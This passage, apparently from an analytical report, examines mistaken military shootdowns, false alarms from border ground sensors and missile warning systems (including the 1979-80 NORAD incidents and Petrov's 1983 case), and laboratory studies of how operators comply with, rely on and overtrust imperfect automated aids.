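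Severe time pressure was not common to all of these shootdowns. The Tehran operators and the Patriot crews had very little time, but the crew of the *Vincennes* had about seven minutes, during which they collected reports that were consistent with one another.

### The limits of accident reports

All of these inquiries began because something had gone badly wrong. Factors that appear in one accident after another may be equally common on nights when nothing happens. To tell whether a broken link raises the risk, an analyst needs to know how often links are broken during comparable operations:

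relative risk = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − q) / q]

Here s is the share of mistaken shootdowns in which a link was missing, and q is the share of all comparable operations in which one was. In the table, s is four-fifths. With that value, if links are missing in 5 per cent of comparable operations, a shootdown is 76 times as likely when a link is missing. If they are missing in 80 per cent, the relative risk is 1, so a shootdown is equally likely whether or not a link is missing. No public source gives q for any of these forces, and five cases are too few to estimate s reliably.

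The same problem affects "recent attack", which applies to every row. Crews who don't expect an attack rarely have missiles ready and permission to fire them, so almost any list of mistaken shootdowns would show this pattern.

Nine airliners left the airport before Flight 752 that day, eight of them after Iran fired its missiles, and none was shot at. These flights give a partial count of the operator's correct decisions, but only if the unit's radar was on. Four of them took off after 04:54, when Iran says that crew members moved the unit 100 metres and introduced the misalignment. If the radar was on, those four also appeared on a false bearing, so the misalignment alone was not enough to cause a launch. But Iran also claims that the unit was on standby until 06:07. In that case, Flight 752 was the first departure the operator saw on the misaligned display, and there were no earlier correct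 decisions to count. The Government of Canada finds the standby claim hard to believe for a unit on high alert. The unit's recorders could settle the matter, but they are in Iran.

The rate of mistaken shootdowns like the *Gettysburg*'s should be calculated from the number of friendly aircraft that approached Navy ships during Houthi attacks, rather than from the 200 Houthi attempts, which count threats. More than 30 surface ships took part in the fighting, and the IFF fault was widespread, yet the *Gettysburg* is the only ship on Toropin's list of recent friendly-fire losses in the region. The *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third F/A-18 that night in almost the same conditions but held fire. Comparing that decision with the shootdown would be valuable, but the press accounts do not include the reason for it.

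Hindsight affects how investigators judge the people involved. The Navy's investigators called the *Gettysburg* captain's decision wrong when they measured it against "the totality of information available" to him. An investigator can spend months putting that information together, while the captain's team did not know that their IFF was failing. Navy officials also stressed that each of the *Truman* group's four accidents was preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). They probably were, but so is almost any accident with several causes, since removing one cause may be enough to prevent it. Calling all four preventable does not show which repair would prevent the most accidents.

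Some criticisms hold up despite this objection. The Canadian team writes that events proved Iran's judgement of "low" risk wrong, but this reasoning is weak because even a small risk sometimes ends in disaster. The team has better evidence from before the take-off. At 03:40 that morning, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace, citing the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification". One aviation authority had therefore foreseen this type of accident two and a half hours before the take-off.

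The organisations that write accident reports often have a stake in the result. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit Flight 752, and bulldozers cleared wreckage before foreign investigators could examine it. The accident board belonged to Iran's civil aviation authority and treated the military's conduct as outside its scope, which left the operator as the main culprit. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, also investigated, and its team found no evidence of a deliberate attack. That finding is more credible because a harsher one would have helped the Canadian government seek reparations.

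The US Navy conducted its own investigation of the *Gettysburg* shootdown and withheld the names and punishments of those involved. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up) and poor cohesion. It mentions neither IFF nor Link 16. The investigation and the Navy's repair bill show that the equipment was also at fault, but someone who read only the summary would think that only people had failed.

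Official terms can also obscure what happened. On the day Central Command explained the F-16's loss, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", Toropin reports. The new term covers a wrong label, a swapped track and a missile that locks on to the wrong aircraft, and each would need a different remedy.

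## Operating records of ground sensors and missile warning systems

Investigators seldom learn how often the equipment involved in an accident had also raised false alarms that did no harm, but ground sensors and missile warning systems have raised enough alarms for their operators to count them. Armies and border police place ground sensors along routes they cannot patrol continuously, and an alert may lead to a patrol or an air strike. Missile warning systems use satellites and radars to detect a nuclear attack, and an alarm could lead to a nuclear launch.

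### How ground sensors work

A seismic sensor turns ground vibrations into an electrical signal. A magnetic sensor detects changes in the local magnetic field when iron or steel passes, and an acoustic sensor is a microphone. Each sensor sends a radio alert when its signal exceeds a threshold.

Many harmless things produce the same signals. Cattle shake the ground, microphones pick up thunder and aircraft, and a farmer's truck contains as much steel as a smuggler's. Operators can make a sensor less sensitive, but it will then miss people who walk softly or are farther away.

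Some of these false alarms are errors in detection, and others are errors in identification. If damp damages a sensor's circuit and triggers a false alarm, a second sensor along the road will not go off, which reveals the error. If a farmer drives past, both sensors will correctly detect a vehicle, but neither can show that the driver is harmless.

Operators therefore learn more from a row of sensors, called a string, than from a single one. If two sensors are 200 metres apart and the second alert comes 150 seconds after the first, something is moving at 4.8 kilometres an hour, or walking pace. If the whole string goes off at once, the likely cause is a storm or an explosion. US Border Patrol staff read their strings this way, according to *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General.

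### Igloo White

In the late 1960s the US Air Force built a bombing campaign around ground sensors. North Vietnam was sending soldiers and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads through neutral Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* reports that observers at one mountain pass counted 2,294 trucks between December 1964 and May 1965. American pilots were already hunting trucks one at a time. *Igloo White*, a history by John Correll in the same magazine, reports that the Jasons, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, offered Defense Secretary Robert McNamara an alternative, a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors across the trail.

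The sensor system, later named Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, according to Correll. Most detected sound or vibration, and one type could transmit what its microphone picked up, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Sensor-Oriented Anti-Infiltration Program Begins*. The sensors' radios were weak, so an aircraft circling overhead relayed their signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. Analysts there used IBM computers to pick out convoys. A string of sensors gave them a convoy's direction and speed, from which they could estimate where it would be when aircraft arrived. The centre passed the target to commanders, who sent the aircraft, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*.

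The US government did not allow large numbers of American ground troops into Laos, so patrols could not routinely check an alert before a strike or inspect the road afterwards. A false alert could waste a flight and its bombs, or lead aircraft to bomb someone else using the road.

The Air Force reported far more trucks destroyed than intelligence analysts believed North Vietnam had lost. Aircrews judged results from the air, often at night, when they could not always tell whether a fire on the ground was a burning truck. Drivers could also repair a damaged truck, which another crew might then hit and count again. These errors made the sensors look more accurate than they were, because a strike on an empty stretch of road could be recorded as a success. There is therefore no reliable count of how many of Igloo White's many alarms were true.

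### Alerts on the US border

The Border Patrol began using seismic and magnetic sensors in the early 1970s and had more than 11,000 by 2005. Each alert opens a computer record called a ticket. A dispatcher radios an agent, who visits the site and reports the cause, and the dispatcher enters the result.

The inspector general's staff collected every ticket from six sectors, three on each border, for five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005.

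| Source of ticket | Tickets | Arrests | Crossers who turned back, escaped or waited near the line | Identified false alarms | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, southwest | 29,710 | 252 (under 1%) | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| Cameras, southwest | 155 | 89 (57%) | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Other sources, mainly people, southwest | 780 | 382 (49%) | 4% | 40% | 7% |
| Sensors, north | 2,077 | 5 (under 1%) | under 1% | 92% | 7% |

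Across both borders, one in 124 sensor alerts led to an arrest. The arrest rate understates the sensors' accuracy, because agents may reach a real crossing too late. In the southwest, about 8 per cent of the alerts with a known cause came from people crossing illegally, including those who got away. Most of the rest had causes such as local traffic, trains and animals.

The alerts of unknown cause make the overall positive predictive value very uncertain. It ranges from about 3 per cent for southwestern alerts, if all the unknown ones were false, to about 65 per cent, if all were true. The DHS Office of Inspector General assumed that the unknown alerts contained few crossings because the explained ones did. That assumption probably leads to too low an estimate, because an agent who arrives an hour late can still attribute an alert to a scheduled train, but a person on foot will have gone.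 Even so, most of the unknown alerts would have to be real crossings for true alerts to outnumber false ones.

Comparing the cameras with the sensors is unfair, as the inspector general acknowledged. A sensor opens a ticket automatically, while a camera ticket exists only if someone has looked at the picture and found it suspicious. The 57 per cent figure, which makes the cameras appear far more accurate, therefore measures the combined performance of a camera and a person.

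### Too many alerts to check

In each southwestern sector, a sensor went off every 44 seconds on average, or nearly 2,000 times a day. If an agent needed 20 minutes to check each alert, a sector would need 27 agents at all times just to check alerts. At one site, the auditors found a single dispatcher handling the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras steered from three keyboards.

Staff were supposed to investigate nearly every alert, except when a storm, an earthquake or blasting explained several at once. In practice, urgent calls took priority. When dispatchers could not pass an alert on in time, or agents were busy or too far away, staff closed the ticket as "Unidentified," "Not Available" or "Unknown." On the northern border, where each sector had an alert about every ten minutes, agents established the cause of 93 per cent. Workload could explain this difference, though northern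 traffic may also have been easier to identify.

The tickets cannot be used to tell whether agents had also stopped trusting the sensors, the "cry wolf" effect that psychologists study in the laboratory, because an agent who ignores an alert leaves the same entry as one who is too busy to answer it. The sectors also recorded results differently. One marked 10,252 sensor tickets "Unidentified" and three "Not Available," while another marked 7,503 "Not Available" and none "Unidentified."

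No sector told the auditors that it was analysing the accuracy of its alerts. Intelligence staff used the alerts to find busy routes and decide where to put agents and more sensors. A few random false alerts do little harm to this kind of analysis, but alerts from local traffic are not random and could make an ordinary farm road look like a smuggling route.

The obvious remedy was to point a camera at whatever had set off the sensor. In 1999 the head of the immigration service told Congress that cameras would turn automatically towards a triggered sensor. By 2005 the government had spent more than $429 million on the programme, but the automatic link between sensors and cameras did not work in any sector the auditors visited. In tests, the camera did not consistently find the right sensor, and the system could not handle several nearby sensors going off in quick succession. There were also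 only 255 working camera sites for about 6,000 miles of border.

Project 28 later tried a similar arrangement with radar. Defense One's *DHS 'virtual fence' and Army's FCS test limits of networked sensors* (2008) describes how its ground sensors alerted nine mobile towers carrying radars and cameras. Record-keeping remained a problem despite the better equipment. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later reviewed the Border Patrol's data on which technologies had assisted its agents, in a report that gives arrest figures for 2016. It found that the Border Patrol still lacked the guidance to keep those data reliable, and so could not properly judge what its surveillance equipment achieved.

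### Counting missile warnings

Missile warning officers also had to deal with harmless events that resembled the target. American satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning missile motor, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, ran the central computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It shared its warnings with the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and with the Pentagon's main and alternate command posts.

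After a series of false alarms, two US senators investigated the missile attack warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of emergency telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to assess the data. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would include the president.

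| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers thus held about seven display conferences a day, and one every four days concerned a possible threat. Some of the routine ones followed a change in a sensor's position or settings, and others followed real missile launches that threatened nobody, so not all of them were false alarms. One of the four threat assessments also concerned real missiles. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during a submarine exercise, and the system's projection of where one of them might land was unusual.

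The number of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a naval officer's master's thesis (Marsh, 1985), counts six at NORAD between 1978 and 1980. Marsh criticises Sennott and Crissey, who had counted every display conference about a possible threat and found 147 in 18 months, a rate about 50 times as high as hers. Their count is a reasonable measure of the duty officers' workload but a much weaker measure of the danger of war, because officers settled nearly all of these cases at the lowest level.

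Possible-threat conferences also became almost twice as frequent in 1980. Marsh attributes the apparent rise in alarms to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The rise therefore does not prove that the equipment was getting worse.

### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A simulated attack in software for testing the computers had somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left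 open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum to President Carter, which a White House aide forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not match their other information. The satellites and radars were working normally and had not detected a launch. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false. By then, NORAD had put its fighters on alert. Ten took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

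The computer staff had seen the risk, and NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive. Test data passed as real twice more the following March. In one case a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and in the other an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors immediately, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Everyone taking part in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, an inexpensive precaution that was not taken for the officers on duty in November.

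### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC's duty officer telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles, but within two minutes of the first display he had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen also showed an attack, with different numbers.

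NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that prepared the message, and some of the zeros became twos, so "000" could turn into "002" or "200." NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, and its staff had no display of what they were sending to the other command posts.

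*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), another of Brown's memoranda to Carter, reports that the same fault had caused a six-second false display on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers installed software to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as before to find the fault. The fault recurred, the new software did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

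Duty officers recognised the June alarms as false within two or three minutes, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). Senators Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were seeing different numbers, and the attack shown on the displays did not develop as a real one would. But on 3 June it took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference. The senators described "an air of confusion" while staff searched for the cause, and they asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began amid the stray data. A false alarm can therefore lead staff to miss a real attack even if nobody believes the alarm.

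### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The United States requires evidence of an attack from two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule known as "dual phenomenology." Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and radars then detect the missile itself as it comes into view. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a motor to the satellite but gives no missile-like radar echo, while a falling piece of an old rocket gives an echo but has no burning motor. The rule works because the two kinds of sensor are unlikely to produce the same false alarm at the same time.

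A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, caused a false alarm on 3 October 1979 when it misidentified a rocket body in a decaying orbit as a submarine-launched missile. An officer telephoned William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom later said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes," according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

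The false data in the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in computers and communications equipment downstream of the sensors, which had made no errors. Officers could discover this because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which look for submarine-launched missiles, sent their readings directly to all four command posts. SAC could compare NORAD's processed warning with the original measurements. If every reading had reached SAC only through NORAD, having two kinds of sensor would have offered much less protection, because one faulty chip could have changed the reports from both. The Patriot units that confirmed one another's mistake in 2003 had no such independent check.

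The radars that confirm a launch may not see the missile until several minutes after the satellites do. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so officers can wait for confirmation, but a missile from a submarine near the coast may leave only a few minutes to detect it, confirm it and respond.

The rule is still in use. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that China has also built both satellites and radars for missile warning. It argues that the Chinese military's emphasis on reacting quickly and fusing data from several sources could weaken the check. Fusion does not have to weaken it, but officers who see only the combined result cannot tell whether two kinds of sensor agreed or a strong reading from one outweighed the lack of a detection by the other.

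### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites, which had just entered service, raised a false alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings. His equipment reported one American missile launch, then others, for a total of five.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the background sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected bright flashes of sunlight into the infrared sensor. As the light caught one cloud after another, the computer reported a new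 launch each time. The five reports therefore had a single cause and were not independent evidence.

Petrov decided that the warning was false and took no action, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also noted that the ground radars had detected nothing, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. This was weak evidence during the first minutes. The radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so missiles from Montana would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first half of their flight.

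Petrov's argument about numbers worked because the false attack was small. It would have failed in the American cases, where the screens showed 200 or 2,000 missiles, and against a real but limited strike. Petrov was judging how the United States would behave, without any new measurement. The Soviet Union apparently obtained a better check the following year, when it stationed another satellite over the Atlantic. The second satellite viewed from a different angle, so the sun could not blind both at once.

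It is uncertain how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers seem to have been calling him for information. It is also unclear who could have ordered a launch that night. Petrov's superiors later investigated his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that had entered service too early.

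### Cheap and costly responses

The consequences of responding help to explain how far people acted on false alarms. On the border, an unnecessary trip took some of an agent's time, so the Border Patrol could send people out on evidence that was usually wrong, but together these trips used up the agents' capacity. For the crews of Igloo White, bombing an empty road was also acceptable. A nuclear launch would have been a catastrophe, and no alarm in the senators' count led to a conference with the president.

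The same contrast appears within the missile alarms. On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines because of a screen display that SAC's duty officer had reason to doubt. Brown explained that the Air Force did this deliberately. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept some armed bombers in the air. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, where they could survive an attack only if they took off quickly, so it alerted their crews on any warning, "however unlikely." A crew could shut down its engines again, and the order to attack required separate decisions by senior leaders.

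Verifying a warning could itself trigger limited responses. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and tell everyone that there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference also put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on alert, and the aircraft took off.

A response that seems minor to one side may alarm the other. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Joint Chiefs tightened the rules that June. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Joint Staff paper, records that SAC would no longer raise its alert until NORAD had confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct data supported it. NORAD also changed the format of its test message and installed a display of what it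 was sending. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. One would expect this if the new rule worked, but nobody has published the counts needed to test it.

High stakes do not guarantee that operators will verify a warning, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Unlike the Patriot crews, NORAD and SAC had several minutes to check the warning, staff at four sites and direct access to independent measurements. These advantages may explain the better outcome just as well as the fear of nuclear war does.

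Opinions differ on how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have ended worse. If the chip had failed during the submarine exercise of March 1980, the satellites would have been reporting real launches while the screens at SAC showed an attack. The trajectories would still have been evidence against an attack on the United States, but the quickest reason for dismissing the alarm, that no sensor had detected a missile, would no longer have applied.

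### What the records leave out

Neither set of records contains a usable count of misses. To count misses at the border, the inspector general would have needed to know how many people tried to cross and how many succeeded, and the Border Patrol could not readily obtain either number. A sensor with a dead battery generates no ticket when an intruder walks past. For missile warning, analysts could partly check for misses by comparing NORAD's detections of Soviet tests with launches known from other intelligence. But no one has ever launched a mass missile attack on the United States, so the records cannot show how reliably the system would detect one, or whether officers who had seen many false alarms would believe the warning. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from causing officers to ignore a real alarm.

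Many false alarms are also missing from the records. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false data caused by its computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen, estimating from memory, told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year. The senators' public report omits the two test-data errors of March 1980 and the six-second alarm of 28 May, which the public did not learn about until the government released Brown's memorandum decades later.

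There are no comparable counts for the Soviet system. The 1983 alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s and became famous because of a decision by one officer, Petrov. Alarms that Soviet officers routinely dismissed would not have attracted such attention, so his case cannot show how often the satellites were wrong or how often other officers judged the alarms correctly.

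## Laboratory experiments on operators with imperfect aids

Laboratory researchers can separate distrust of an alarm from a lack of time to check it, which the Border Patrol's tickets did not allow. They control the workload and the aid's errors, and they know the right answer on every trial.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting on the alarm when it sounds, as when a crew fires because the computer reports a missile. Reliance is carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent, as when a crew looks away from the radar because the computer reports nothing.

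For an ideal operator, compliance depends on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance depends on the share of silences that are correct. Frequent false alarms should therefore make people respond to alarms slowly or not at all, but should not make them more watchful when the system is silent. Psychologists call this loss of compliance the "cry wolf" effect.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction on 32 students in four groups of eight. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 half-minute trials. In three of the groups, a synthetic voice announced these failures. One group's aid was perfect. The other two aids were each right in 60 per cent of trials, but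 one's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors in 80 trials | – | 0 | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

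Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. The cry-wolf effect mostly delayed their responses. They accepted 93 per cent of the true alarms but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even after checking, they accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms.

The aid's misses affected reliance but not compliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted every alarm immediately. When the aid was silent, they watched the gauge closely and overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures it had missed, but they tracked the ball less accurately as a result.

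False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, and the researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. They evidently kept checking it, because they tracked the ball worse than the perfect-aid group even in trials without an alarm. An earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded eye movements during simulated drone missions with aids that were also 60 per cent reliable. Frequent false alerts again drew people's eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

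Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The voice interrupted 72 trials in the false-alarm group and only eight in the miss group, so the interruptions alone may have been disruptive. A false alarm is also more noticeable than a miss and may damage trust in the whole system. The students may also have glanced at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

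The conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses rests mainly on results from the gauge task. The two imperfect aids did not differ significantly in their effect on tracking, but with groups of about eight, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The students were also told to treat both tasks as equally important, whereas a ship's captain may accept many slow responses to avoid one missed missile. Reduced compliance is not always a mistake, since an operator is right to doubt every alarm when nearly all of them are false, as in the Iraqi example.

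### Aids for telling friend from foe

Students also overreact to an aid's errors when the task is finding soldiers. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, and asked them to say, with help from an automated aid, whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students expected the aid to be good, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable, an example of algorithm aversion.

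Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The Cameron results suggest that explaining to Patriot crews why their system errs would not be enough and could even increase overtrust. Crews would also need to know how often the errors occur and in what circumstances.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied the effect of telling people how reliable an identification aid is. They simulated an infantry version of IFF, in which a device on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet and reports "unknown" if there is no reply. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot, with and without the aid. The researchers varied how often "unknown" really meant an enemy and told half the participants this figure.

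The researchers measured reliance by how far the aid's response shifted a participant's threshold for shooting. Participants who were told how reliable the aid's "unknown" response was adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. This is good evidence that disclosing an aid's reliability helps when the disclosed figure is correct.

In the field, the share of "unknown" responses that come from enemies would change with the mix of friends and enemies. If nine in ten friendly transponders work, that share is about 91 per cent in a place with as many enemies as friends. Where friends outnumber enemies nine to one, it falls to 53 per cent, although the equipment works just as well. A soldier who had memorised the first figure would have the wrong threshold for shooting in the second setting, and would be more likely to shoot a friend.

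*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire test in which twelve military police soldiers fired rifles at friendly and threat targets, using an identification system that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and visibility had a significant effect on the results. Poor visibility matters for any such aid because a soldier who cannot see the target clearly has less independent evidence for correcting a wrong label. The test was physically much closer to combat than an experiment using slides, but the soldiers were not under fire, and a sample of 12 could give only rough estimates.

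### Redirecting a missile on wrong advice

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target.

Researchers trained engineering students for about an hour and a half, excluded six who failed a quiz, and tested the other 64 with a printed table of missiles and targets. In one trial, shaded circles in the table showed an algorithm's rating of how well each candidate missile suited the target. In the other, the students had no recommendation. Classmates timed them with stopwatches. For half the students, the aided trial included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its recommendation wrong.

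Students decided significantly faster with the recommendation, which explained about 37 per cent of the variation in decision time left after allowing for other factors. Overall accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.22), but students who received a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). The two groups decided equally quickly, which suggests that many students given a wrong recommendation did not notice the conflict, since resolving it would probably have taken longer.

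The evidence for automation bias is weaker than the second p-value implies. The researchers used the McNemar test, which compares pairs of answers from the same people, but different students received the correct and the incorrect recommendations. Those given the incorrect recommendation also had to work an extra piece of intelligence into their answer, which could have caused errors even without advice from a computer. The researchers say their test does not establish cause and effect.

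They chose a cautious design for the next prototype, in which the computer listed the missiles that could reach the target and the controller chose among them. A controller could not search 128 missiles by hand for those with enough fuel and the right warhead, so the computer kept that task, which has a definite answer. Choosing the best missile, however, may depend on facts that nobody has entered into the computer.

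### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested an aid whose advice was random. Participants in a simulated drone campaign were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

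A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision belonged to the participant. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Experiment 1 (in person) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
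| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time, so being asked twice was not enough to change their minds. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen, and in the online experiment people reversed 68 per cent of answers with a talkative humanoid and 65 per cent with a plain machine that displayed text.

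The participants were selective about when they reversed their answers. They did so more often when they had been less confident and when their first answer had been wrong. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale.

Given that belief, switching was reasonable. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer in a disagreement to any independent adviser who is right more often. The participants' belief about the robot was wrong, but they had almost no way to correct it, because the researchers never told them which answers were right. Frequent disagreement was only a weak clue, because even a robot that was right 95 per cent of the time would have agreed with a typical participant in only about 70 per cent of trials,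 with about a one-in-eight chance of agreeing in six or fewer of 12.

The experiments therefore show that people will follow an unknown machine when they are unsure and get no feedback. They do not show that people defer to a machine more than to another person, since every adviser was a robot. They also do not show how often a drone crew would reverse a correct identification, because Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the picture task to model military target identification. A real crew could look at the picture again, whereas these participants had to rely on memory.

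### Time pressure

Time pressure can make people rely more on an aid, and it can also make them worse at the task regardless of what the aid recommends. To separate these effects, researchers need to vary the aid's reliability as well as the time available. If time pressure only adds errors, performance should fall whether the aid is good or bad. If it increases reliance, performance may improve with an aid that is better than the person and should fall with one that is worse.

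Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied time pressure and the aid's reliability in a simulated search for targets from a drone. Participants under time pressure were more likely to follow the aid, and their performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not. The improvement is evidence of greater reliance on the aid, because a general increase in errors could not have produced it.

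The improvement also shows that the unhurried participants had trusted the good aid too little. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time tended to override a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid. The study's results suggest that the benefit appears only when targets are hard to find.

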